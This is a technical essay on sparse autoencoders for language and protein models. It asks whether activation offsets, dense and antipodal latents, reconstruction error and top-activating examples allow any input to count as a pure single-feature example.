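Nearly every activation vector contains a constant offset, several signals that vary from token to token but are rarely zero, and a remainder that SAEs fail to reconstruct. An analyst can subtract the offset. The varying signals are a greater obstacle, because an input that activates one of them is not a pure example of any other feature. Even when only one SAE latent is active, the input may not be a pure example, because the remainder may contain other features.

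### The mean activation

The mean activation μ is the average of a layer's activation vectors over many inputs. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, compare its length with the typical variation around it:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here σ lists the standard deviation of each of the d entries, after rescaling puts all vectors on the same scale. The average squared length of a vector is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so the mean accounts for γ²/(1 + γ²) of it. In GPT-2, γ is below 1 and this share is less than half. In a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, γ is about 8 and the share is 98.5 percent. In AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, γ is about 15 and the share is 99.6 percent. Two unrelated inputs to AlphaFold3 therefore have almost the same activation vector until the analyst subtracts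 the mean.

An SAE's offset b can absorb the mean, but training may adjust it too slowly. In synthetic data with γ at 5 or less, b reached about 99 percent of the mean within 200,000 training steps. With γ at 30 or more, it was only 50 to 70 percent of the way there after 2 million steps. The latents learn the mean faster because a small change in their weights has a large effect when the inputs are large.

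Some latents then fire on every input. Suppose one entry of the vector is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on that entry receives a constant +10 and always fires, while one with a weight of −0.01 receives −10 and never fires. The code now represents the constant instead of the offset doing so, and no input looks like a pure single-feature example, even though the network represents no additional feature.

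The remedy is to set b to the centre of the data before training. On ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents then captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 61 without this step. According to Simon and colleagues, b started at the mean in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues but not in later SAEs from Anthropic, and McDougall and colleagues started it at zero for Gemma 3. The choice made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low.

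Subtracting the mean does not remove variation that many inputs share. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of 4,096 directions account for 99 percent of the variance around the mean, so nearly every centred vector is mostly a mixture of those four directions.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

A few tokens carry a second, much larger constant. In the middle layers of many language models, a handful of entries in the first token's vector are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. Researchers call these entries massive activations. The tokens that have them are often attention sinks, which means they receive a large share of later tokens' attention regardless of their meaning.

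Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every vocabulary item of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the items produced massive activations there, but they rarely did at later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector towards a direction that an early layer greatly amplifies. A layer near the end of the network cancels the result. Full stops and line breaks sometimes go through the same process. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single entry of the vector that enters the amplifying layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

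The vectors of spike tokens can look like pure examples. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length, and the results for different spike tokens have cosines close to 1 with each other. One atom can account for nearly all of such a vector. If that atom has strength 1,000 and fifty other features have strength 10, the purity score is 0.995, but the fifty features are still present. The dominant feature indicates little more than that the token comes first. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a fixed first token's state does not depend on the text after it, so more text doesn't help.

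Massive activations are not inevitable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter models and found that adding one normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved predictions.

Only a few tokens have massive activations, but attention sinks may also affect the activations of other tokens. When a token attends to a sink, the attention head adds a nearly constant vector to the token's activation, scaled by how strongly the token attends to the sink. This would be a signal with a fixed direction and varying strength, which centring cannot remove. The signal may be small, and its size depends on each head's weights.

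### Dense latents

In an SAE, signals that are rarely zero appear as dense latents. Researchers long suspected that these latents were by-products of SAE training. Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, mostly with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

For the main experiment, they trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer of the model. They then zeroed the activations in the subspace spanned by its dense latents and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the SAE trained on those activations still learned many dense ones. Both results held for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

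The dense signals therefore come from the activations. The control matched the number of latents but not the amount of variance removed, so the experiment does not show what distinguishes the dense subspace apart from its density. It also does not show that each dense latent is a feature. In an earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the subspace stayed the same when SAE training started from different random weights, but the individual latents changed. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. SAE settings also affect how many latents are dense. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on GPT-2 Small began to drift towards solutions with many dense latents at 256 active latents per token, and especially at 512.

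The figures for layer 25 imply that the SAE has about 105 dense latents. By definition, each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, so an average token activates more than ten of them. If the latents activated independently, fewer than 2 tokens in 100,000 would activate none. The last two layers have more dense latents than the middle of the network, so layer 25 is close to the worst case for Gemma 2 2B.

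McDougall and colleagues trained an SAE without dense latents by adding a penalty on frequent latents, which eliminated all those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. But a commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about such penalties, objects that frequent latents may be directions of a dense subspace, in which case a penalty might only split them into rarer pieces. Splitting them would not make activations any purer. If ten latents, each active on a different 9 percent of tokens, replace one latent active on 90 percent, then 90 percent of tokens still have one of them active.

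### Antipodal pairs

Most of the densest latents come in antipodal pairs, whose atoms point in nearly opposite directions. Together, the two latents encode positive and negative values along one line. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues gave each latent an antipodality score. For every other latent, they multiplied the cosine of the two encoder directions by the cosine of the two atoms, and they kept the largest product. Near-duplicate latents would also score near 1, but none occurred, so a score near 1 means that both cosines are near −1. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also held in GPT-2 and in SAEs of a different design.

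The workshop version reports that the two latents in a pair are never active on the same token, so their frequencies can be added. If one is active on 50 percent of tokens and the other on 45 percent, the signal is absent from only 5 percent, although it seems absent about half the time when either latent is considered alone.

Even that silence is partly a convention. The zero point of the line depends on the offset b and on the threshold below which the SAE sets a latent to zero. If a line encodes how far a token is into its sentence and b sits at the average, then tokens in mid-sentence have neither latent active. Moving b along the line would make the first words of sentences silent instead. An input can thus become a pure example of some other feature because of where the analyst put zero. (Opposite atoms also cause trouble for methods that search for extreme rays.)

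### Could the dense signals be silent?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted less than half of the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes. A real token could entirely lack the signal for some of these classes, but not for others.

Position latents track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Researchers found them by correlating each latent's direction with these distances across 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. Sentence and paragraph signals are prominent before layer 10, while the signal for position in the whole text is present throughout the network. Every token has a position in the text, so this last signal can be absent only where its value happens to be zero.

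The same applies to a group of latents connected with the entropy of the model's output, which is its uncertainty about the next token. They lie largely in directions that barely affect the scores of individual tokens. In layer 25, only 0.4 percent of all latents lie substantially in these directions, but 40 percent of the dense ones do. Deleting one pair made the model more certain. This effect shrank when the researchers also froze the final rescaling step, which suggests that the model uses these directions to lengthen the vector so that rescaling weakens everything else. Every prediction has some uncertainty, so every token has this property. However, some latents in these directions had little effect on entropy, and their role is unknown.

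Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Layer 25 has 114 of them, of which 21 are dense. The latent for "R" is active on 16 percent of tokens and the one for "U" on 11 percent, but the alphabet latents are rarely all inactive at once. If the 21 dense ones were independent, they would all be inactive on at most 11 percent of tokens.

In early layers, some dense latents respond to "meaningful words" (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Whether a word belongs to this category predicts whether such a latent fires, with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one pair from layer 2, one latent fires on meaningful words and the opposite latent fires on function words such as "the" and "in", so a function word reverses the signal instead of removing it.

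One antipodal pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. Its atoms have a cosine above 0.75 with that direction, and changing the SAE's width or L0 did not remove them. An activation's value along this direction is zero only when the input is average in that respect.

Context-binding latents, found mainly in the middle layers, stand for different things in different texts. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and separated healthcare from a press conference in another. Both latents in a pair might be inactive in some passages, perhaps at the start of a text before any topic is established. But once one is active, it tends to stay active for many tokens, so none of those tokens is a pure example of another feature.

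### What SAEs fail to rebuild

A single active latent is good evidence of purity only if the SAE's reconstruction error is small, and in current SAEs it is usually substantial. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of statistics on one Gemma Scope SAE, gives an average length of 149 for the activation vectors and 138 for the reconstructions, with about 80 latents active. It also gives a reconstruction bias of 1.00, which means that rescaling the reconstructions would not reduce the error. The error is therefore at right angles to the reconstruction on average. By Pythagoras, its length is roughly √(149² − 138²), or 56, so it accounts for about 14 percent of the activation's squared length.

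A stricter purity score would add the squared error to the denominator:

z_i² / (Σ_j z_j² + ‖error‖²)

With an error of length 56, an input with only one active latent would need a strength of about 245 to score 0.95, which is far greater than the length of the average activation vector. A nearly pure input in this layer would therefore need a much smaller error than usual.

SAE error falls only slowly as more latents are allowed to be active. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 reduced the error on image captions by 27 percent for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models and 23 percent for the larger. The paper treats such errors as small enough to justify a sparse model of the activations. That is reasonable on average, but a pure single-feature example has to meet a much stricter standard.

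Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found structure in much of the remainder, which an analyst could perhaps ignore if it were random noise. They fitted a linear map from activation vectors to SAE errors on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, which suggests that there are whole subspaces that the SAEs mostly fail to learn. The error's size was even more predictable, and larger SAEs did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

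The part that the map could not predict seems different in kind from the part it could. In middle layers, it stayed about the same size as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, and SAEs trained on it did worse and had less interpretable latents. But when Engels and colleagues left out either part, the model's predictions got worse in proportion to that part's size.

SAEs miss some structure because of their training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares the broad Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained only on clinical text. When tested on clinical text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. The broad SAEs had evidently missed features that an SAE could have represented.

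Any sparse code may fail to capture another part of the activation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a vector that combines one concentrated cue with variation spread evenly over about k other directions. An SAE that keeps K latents recovers a strong enough cue, but it captures at most a share of about K log k / k of the spread-out variation, which goes to zero as k grows. The code then shows one clear feature while most of the rest of the vector ends up in the reconstruction error, so an analyst could easily mistake the input for a pure example.

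The remainder also holds practically useful information. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear classifiers to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, classifiers given only the SAE's reconstruction did significantly worse than classifiers given the original activations. Some of the information that helped the better classifiers was therefore in the remainder, so a count of active latents would miss it.

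*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends separately testing several possible causes of low L0 with large reconstruction error: the geometry of the representation, the limit on active latents, gaps in the training data, and an encoder that misses the best code. A better encoder might reduce the error on an apparently pure input, but it could do so by finding more active latents.

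Artificially simple inputs may not produce single-feature activations. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) studied a small model trained on children's stories and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that inputs unlike the training data need more active latents and often leave a larger error. An isolated word or an odd string of symbols may therefore look simple to a person but produce a more complicated activation.

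### Subtracting the background

A natural reply is that the background doesn't matter, because an analyst can remove it and look for pure examples in what is left. For the constant part, this works: once b is right, subtracting it loses nothing that differs between inputs. For dense signals, the analyst has to remove a whole subspace. If P is the projection onto that subspace, each activation vector becomes

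(I − P)(x − b) = Σ z_i (I − P)D_i + (I − P) error

Every dense atom inside the subspace drops out of the sum, whatever its strength, and each sparse atom loses its component in the subspace. The roughly 105 dense latents in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B span at most that many of the model's 2,304 dimensions, so an atom in a random direction would lose less than 5 percent of its squared length on average.

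Real atoms are not random. For example, layer 25 has a dense latent for next tokens that start with "C" and a rare one, active on 0.6 percent of tokens, for those that start with "cu". The rare atom probably has a large component along the dense one, which projection would remove. In the worst case, projection could make two features indistinguishable. The atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) differ only in their second coordinate, so removing that coordinate leaves the same vector for both. An input with both features active would then look like a pure example of one.

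One could instead use the SAE to estimate each dense latent's strength on each token and subtract only that amount. This would preserve the sparse features if the estimates were right. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues caution that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own dense features. Sparse features that overlap the subspace can also contribute to the estimates.

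PCA whitening, which Simon and colleagues used for layers such as those of Evo1, keeps every direction and rescales the activations until they vary equally in all of them. This can make an input more nearly pure by shrinking dense signals. But like any invertible map, whitening doesn't change which strengths in the code are zero, so it can't make an impure input exactly pure.

Even after a successful subtraction, the remaining features are not sparse enough. The Gemma 3 SAEs of McDougall and colleagues have no latents above the 10 percent threshold, but even at their lowest L0 target, pure occurrences would be very rare if features were independent.

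Context-binding latents are the hardest background to subtract, because it is unclear whether they are background. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one side of a pair of latents. Another language model then judged which side's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of continuations unclear when it compared them with passages from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when it compared them with passages from other texts. Some increase is expected, because a continuation has more in common with its own text than with others. But the continuations also took up specific ideas from the text, which is evidence that the direction refers to whatever the current topic is.

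If that is right, projecting out the direction deletes the topic of the passage, which may be the feature the analyst wants to isolate. Leaving it in gives most tokens in the passage an extra active feature. An input on which only this latent was active would be pure according to its code, but an analyst could not tell from the atom alone whether the input was about a casino or healthcare. The latent may instead represent one abstract property that people find hard to name. The direction would then have a fixed meaning, and an analyst could treat it like any other dense signal. The steering results do not rule out either reading.

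## Are the inputs that activate a feature most strongly close to pure?

A latent's maximally activating examples, the inputs on which its activation is highest, are probably not close to pure as a rule, although direct evidence is scarce. An example can be close to pure if one feature is strong enough to make everything else in the activation vector small by comparison, but a high activation can also come from a mixture of features whose atoms overlap with the latent's own. Most published evidence about these examples concerns whether people can see what they have in common, not how many features each one activates.

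### How researchers collect top examples

The basic procedure is to run many texts or images through a network, record a latent's activation on each, and keep the inputs with the highest activations. A person or a language model then looks at the top ten or twenty and guesses what the latent represents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, cut text into 16-token sequences and rank them by the latent's highest activation in each. A language model reads the top 20, along with the token that activated the latent most.

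Purity is a property of the activation vector at a single token, but some methods rank longer passages. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025), for example, averages a latent's activation over passages of 512 tokens. Such a passage has a separate activation vector for every token, so it has no single purity score.

If a feature's strength varies widely while the strengths of the other features active on the same input stay the same, its top examples will be nearly pure. With fifty other features active at strength 1, a feature at strength 10 has a purity score of 0.67. At strength 20 the score is 0.89, and at 31 it is 0.95. But if some inputs have larger activations overall, all their features may be stronger, and doubling every strength leaves the score unchanged.

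The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly tend to be unusual. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the sentence vectors in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each of the layer's 768 neurons, they listed the ten questions that activated it most strongly, out of 164,246 from Quora. The 1 percent of questions whose vectors lay farthest from the others filled 48 percent of the places on these lists. One question, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, appeared on 56 lists. Rescaling all vectors to the same length left the lists largely unchanged, so vector length was not the main reason. These outliers could be pure, since one very strong feature can raise the activations of many neurons at once, but they could equally be unusual combinations of features.

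### How selection can favour mixtures

The simplest way to measure feature i is to project the activation vector onto its atom. The result, or readout, is

D_i · (x − b) = z_i + Σ_j z_j cos θ_ij + D_i · error

where the sum runs over all other features and θ_ij is the angle between atoms i and j. The sum is the interference. Leaving the error aside, a pure input with z_i = 1 scores 1. Now take an input with z_i = 0.9 and ten companions at strength 0.5, each of whose atoms has a cosine of 0.05 with atom i. It scores 0.9 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.15, so it ranks above the pure input. Its purity score is only 0.81/3.31, or about 0.24.

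Companions with negative cosines lower the readout, but the examples at the top of the list are those in which companions raise it. Suppose that feature i always has strength 1 when it occurs, and that half of its occurrences are pure. In the other half, companions raise or lower the readout equally often. A quarter of the occurrences then have readouts above 1, and all of them are mixtures. The top quarter of the list therefore contains no pure examples, even though half of the full list is pure.

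This effect is weaker if the feature's own strength varies a lot. Let σ_z be the standard deviation of its strength and σ_I that of the interference. If the two are independent and roughly normal, the feature's own strength accounts for an average share of

σ_z² / (σ_z² + σ_I²)

of the amount by which a top readout exceeds the mean. Interference accounts for the rest. With 100 companions at strength 0.5 and cosines of plus or minus 0.05 at random, σ_I is 0.5 × 0.05 × √100, or 0.25. If σ_z is also 0.25, half of the excess is interference. If σ_z is 1, only about 6 percent is.

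Even a perfect ranking by z_i would not rank inputs by purity, because purity also depends on the companions' strengths. With those 100 companions, a feature at strength 4 has a purity score of only 0.39.

### What an SAE encoder corrects

An SAE's encoder improves on plain projection. It computes

f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + β_i)

where the direction w_i and the bias β_i are both learned. A negative bias prevents weak interference from activating the latent when its feature is absent. But it subtracts the same amount from every readout, so it doesn't change their order. With a bias of −0.2, the pure input in the example above scores 0.8 and the mixture 0.95. Designs that apply a threshold or keep only the k largest latents can remove an input from the list, but they don't reorder the inputs that remain.

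Because the learned direction w_i need not equal the atom D_i, training could find a w_i that is at right angles to the atoms of all ten companions and still gives a readout of 1 for the pure input. The mixture would then score 0.9 and rank second. But w_i has only d entries, so under superposition it generally can't be at right angles to all the other atoms. Cancelling the strongest or most common interference reduces the training loss most, and the rest remains. Zhang and Wang found that encoder directions are typically almost at right angles to the mean activation, so a latent does not fire merely because of what all inputs share.

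An encoder can also make a latent fire only when a companion feature is present. Zhang and Wang describe this as feature sharding, in which several latents have nearly the same atom but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for the language model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on definite articles and another on possessives such as "whose". Their atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.21. In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Adding either atom to the model's activations had a similar effect on its predictions. If the two latents represent one feature, each latent's top examples all contain that feature together with the same grammatical companion.

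Other features in the same input may also switch a latent off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looks for latents that are active on prompts containing a noun but inactive when compatible adjectives are added. It distinguishes latents whose encoder output before the ReLU is close to zero from those whose output is strongly negative, and interprets the strongly negative outputs as suppression. The adjectives may also change what the model represents about the noun, so interference may not be the only cause. In either case, the list of inputs that activate a latent most strongly can leave out inputs that contain its feature.

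### What a shared theme shows

A latent whose top examples share an obvious theme may still have more than one meaning, since it may respond to something else at lower activations or in other texts. Even a latent with one meaning may have no pure examples.

Pure examples don't necessarily share a theme either. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every sentence represents exactly one concept, and a direction that combines ten concepts. The ten sentences that score highest along that direction might each represent a different concept and seem to have nothing in common. They call a sentence's concentration on one concept its "concept purity", which is close to purity as defined here, but their experiments measure themes.

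Those experiments gave early evidence that top examples can be misleading. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and often began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people handling documents and other objects. Across four datasets, the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct themes each.

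Two annotators looked for a theme in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found one in 80 percent of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, 82 percent of the sets that most strongly activated a random direction, and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. A visible theme is therefore poor evidence that a direction is a feature.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the themes partly to the fact that BERT's representations of similar sentences are close together, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction resemble one another. Similar sentences plausibly share several features, so a strong theme can be a sign that the sentences have other features in common besides the one being studied.

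A later human study also tests whether top examples share a recognizable theme. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for a comparison of neurons and dictionary atoms in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or atom and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two further images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

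In the first experiment, participants could often succeed by noticing that the two sets showed different kinds of object, so the later experiments drew the contrasting images from the same or related categories. Accuracy was then 76.2 percent for neurons and 85.1 percent for atoms on ResNet50, and 77.1 and 81.5 percent on VGG16. The atoms came from non-negative matrix factorisation, not an SAE. For each neuron, the method learned ten atoms from the 300 images that activated the neuron most, and the study used the atom that was most often the strongest.

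These results are good evidence that people recognise the themes of dictionary atoms more easily, but they do not show how many other atoms each image activated. A participant could also succeed by recognising something else that the images share. If the top images for "wheel" all show a road too, looking for roads may work as well as looking for wheels.

### Does a latent have one meaning?

The examples that activate a latent most strongly make its meaning look clearer than it is. To avoid this, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each latent's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. An annotator scored 412 intervals for how well they fitted a single interpretation, without knowing which examples came from neurons and which from latents. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.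 Intervals with higher activations fitted better than those with lower ones.

Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script fires mostly on Arabic, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the latent. Arabic accounts for 25 percent of tokens when the latent is barely active and 98 percent when its activation is above 5. They suggest that a latent could behave inconsistently at low activations if its direction is at a slight angle to the true feature, which would let other features activate it weakly. At high activations, the latent is nearly perfectly selective for Arabic script, but the inputs are not pure because several other latents in the same SAE also fire on Arabic text.

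Kopf and colleagues look for multiple meanings within the top examples. Their method, PRISM, takes 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of a neuron's or latent's activations and sorts them into five clusters by content. A language model describes each cluster, and low average similarity among the five descriptions indicates several meanings. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it ranged from quantities to indefinite articles. Seven people rated eight neurons and latents in the same way, and their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's.

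Latents from Gemma Scope had the most similar descriptions of any group that Kopf and colleagues tested. One latent, for example, had five descriptions that all concerned time but differed in context. But the descriptions of the Gemma Scope latents predicted activation poorly. A language model wrote new texts to fit each description, and the researchers checked whether these activated the latent more than random texts did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.43, and each latent's best description averaged only 0.54. The similarity of the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that each latent has one meaning.

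Varied descriptions are also hard to interpret. A feature for numbers might appear in recipes, sports reports and invoices, and a method that clusters whole passages could describe those topics instead of the feature. PRISM would then count several meanings for a latent that has only one.

Other studies compare a latent's activations across categories chosen in advance. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. About 38 percent of the listed neurons were on all four lists, compared with about 18 percent of the listed latents in an SAE with 16,000 latents. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tests words with several senses. In SAEs for GPT-2, between 18 and 32 percent of the active latents in each layer did not distinguish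 the senses of a word, and quadrupling the number of latents hardly changed this. One latent responded about equally to 232 ambiguous words, including "church", "kick" and "cell".

A latent that is active on all parts of speech, or on 232 unrelated words, could have several meanings or one very general meaning. The distinction hardly matters for purity, because in both cases the latent is active alongside whatever more specific features those words activate.

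### How much else is active on a top example?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how many other latents are active on a latent's top examples, or of how much of the activation belongs to the target latent. Individual cases differ. On the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", the bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was active together with several closely related ones. Bricken and colleagues report that their DNA latent is the only one active by the end of a long DNA sequence.

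The DNA case is the closest thing to a documented pure example, but it comes from an SAE with 4,096 latents on a one-layer model. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's output raised the model's loss by 21 percent of the increase caused by deleting the layer, so the SAE misses some of what the layer represents. Bricken and colleagues describe the tokens in this example by their place in the DNA sequence, not by how strongly the latent activates on them. DNA sequences have no ordinary grammar, topic or style, so a small model has little else to represent once it has recognised one. Long, monotonous passages of a familiar kind may therefore be a better place to look for pure examples than the inputs that activate a latent most strongly.

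The nearest systematic measurement is by Zhang and Wang, who define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input:

ρ_i = f_i / Σ_j f_j

Dominance is a stricter measure than the purity score because it does not square the strengths. A latent at strength 10 with fifty others at strength 1 has a dominance of 0.17 but a purity score of 0.67. High dominance guarantees a high purity score if the atoms have unit length. The squared strengths of the other latents can't add up to more than the square of their total strength, so a latent with dominance ρ has a purity score of at least ρ²/(ρ² + (1 − ρ)²), which is about 0.99 when ρ is 0.9.

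However, Zhang and Wang average dominance over all inputs, including those on which the latent is inactive. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has a mean dominance of at most 0.00001, even if it is the only active latent every time it fires. Dividing the mean by the latent's firing frequency would give its average share when active, but not its share on the inputs that activate it most strongly.

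In their results, which cover more than 600 SAEs, the ten latents that fire most often in an SAE account for a median of 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30 percent. The quarter of latents with the highest mean dominance had slightly less reliable explanations. A language model used only the explanation to rank three examples by activation, and got the order right 61.8 percent of the time for these latents and 64.1 percent for the others. Guessing would be right one time in six.

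Few top examples are probably pure, also because many other latents are usually active at the same time. The two SAEs that Fereidouni and colleagues compared averaged 116 and 93 active latents. If 92 of 93 active latents are equally strong, the remaining one must be about 42 times as strong as each of them to reach a purity score of 0.95.

Researchers could answer this question with existing SAEs. They could randomly sample latents and take the 100 tokens that activate each one most strongly, using at most one token per text and excluding first tokens, whose massive activations would distort the results. For each token, they would count the other active latents and compute the purity score with the reconstruction error included. Repeating this for tokens with middling activations would show whether purity rises with activation. Top examples could serve as pure examples if their scores approached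 1 in SAEs of several widths, but not if the scores levelled off at, say, 0.3.

Synthetic data would show whether the SAE's own estimate of purity is reliable. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It already compares the number of active latents with the true number of active features, so finding the true purity of each latent's top examples would take little extra work. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an SAE inputs that each contain only one feature and counts how many of these features activate each latent. This tests how latents respond to pure inputs, but not whether the inputs that activate a latent most strongly are pure.

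### Averaging over top examples

Even if no single top example is pure, the average of many could point nearly along the feature's atom. The average of N examples is

x̄ − b = z̄_i D_i + Σ_j z̄_j D_j + average error

where a bar marks an average over the examples. Suppose that the target has strength 10 and that 5,000 other features are each active on 1 percent of tokens at strength 1, independently of the target and of one another. A single example has about fifty companions and a purity score of 0.67. Over 100 examples, each companion's average strength is only about 0.01, with random variation of about the same size. Their squared strengths add up to about 1, so the score for the average is 0.99.

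That score ignores overlap between atoms, which matters more here. The companions' average strengths are tiny but never negative, so their contributions add up if their atoms tend to point the same way. If the atoms have an average cosine of 0.022, the companions' part of the average has a squared length of about 56, compared with 100 for the target's part. Using more examples barely reduces this, but subtracting the average of ordinary inputs removes the expected contribution of independent companions, because they are just as common on those inputs.

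Companion features that all the top examples share are harder to remove. If one companion has strength 5 on every top example, the score stays near 0.8 however many examples the analyst averages. Subtracting the ordinary average helps only to the extent that the companion is also common elsewhere. For example, if "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, the average for "dog" always contains some of "animal".

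Using examples from varied sources should weaken companion features that depend on the type of text. The themes of BERT's neurons changed from one dataset to another, so averaging over several datasets would reduce the features specific to each. An analyst could similarly take equal numbers of examples from each of PRISM's clusters. Neither step removes a companion that the encoder requires, as in feature sharding.

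Selecting examples by their readout also biases their average. If activations are normally distributed, the average of inputs with high readouts along a direction w differs from the overall average by a multiple of Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. This difference is biased towards the directions in which activations vary most, which may be those of dense latents. Multiplying it by the inverse of C corrects the bias but only gives back a multiple of w, the direction the analyst started with. This holds for random directions too, so a stable average is not evidence of a feature. Averaging can improve on w only because real activations are not normally distributed. For example, sparse features are usually absent and occasionally strong.

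An average that points almost exactly along an atom is still not a pure example, because no input produced it. But it could replace one in a method that needs only the atom's direction.

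## Are latents that fire on a single token pure examples?

A single-token latent shows that an SAE has a direction for one vocabulary item. That item is a pure example only if no other latent fires on it, which is rarely if ever true. In the layers with published figures, SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma average between 12 and 141 active latents per token. The closest approximation to a pure example is at the start of GPT-2 Small, where activation vectors contain nothing from the surrounding text.

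### Activations before attention

A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding. Only later does it use attention to bring in information from other tokens. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text, so token t at position s has the activation vector

x = E_t + P_s

where E_t is the embedding and P_s is the position vector. Newer models such as Pythia handle position inside the attention step, so at this point their activation vector is E_t alone.

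An analyst could treat each vocabulary item as a feature and its embedding as that feature's atom. In Pythia, every input would then be a pure example of its own token identity, and separability would hold. But this dictionary has one atom per distinct data point, so it only restates the embedding table. In GPT-2, every input would have two active features, a token and a position, and neither would ever occur alone. The analyst could avoid this by using only tokens at one position and including P_s in the offset b.

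Token identity may also be a bundle of smaller features. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) factorised the centred embeddings of several models, using eight atoms per dimension, and explained over 90 percent of their variance. For the GPT-2 tokens "season" and "physics", it lists the three strongest atoms and the tokens that activate each atom most. Each list suggests a natural interpretation, while the words nearest to the embedding of "season" are more mixed. To find features that numbers share, such as their last digit, *Successor Heads* (2023) applied an SAE with 512 latents to token vectors after the first MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). The SAE represented each token with a set of latents.

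The evidence that embeddings are sums of only a few features is weaker. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding, and on random noise with the same mean and variance. The SAEs did better on the word vectors than on the noise, but by a smaller margin than they did on synthetic data built from sparse features. An embedding could therefore contain a few clear features and a remainder that no small set of atoms captures.

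### An SAE on GPT-2's embeddings

Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* describes an SAE by Joseph Bloom for this point in GPT-2 Small. The SAE has 24,576 latents, but GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 items, so more than half of the items cannot have a latent of their own. About 12 latents are active on an average token.

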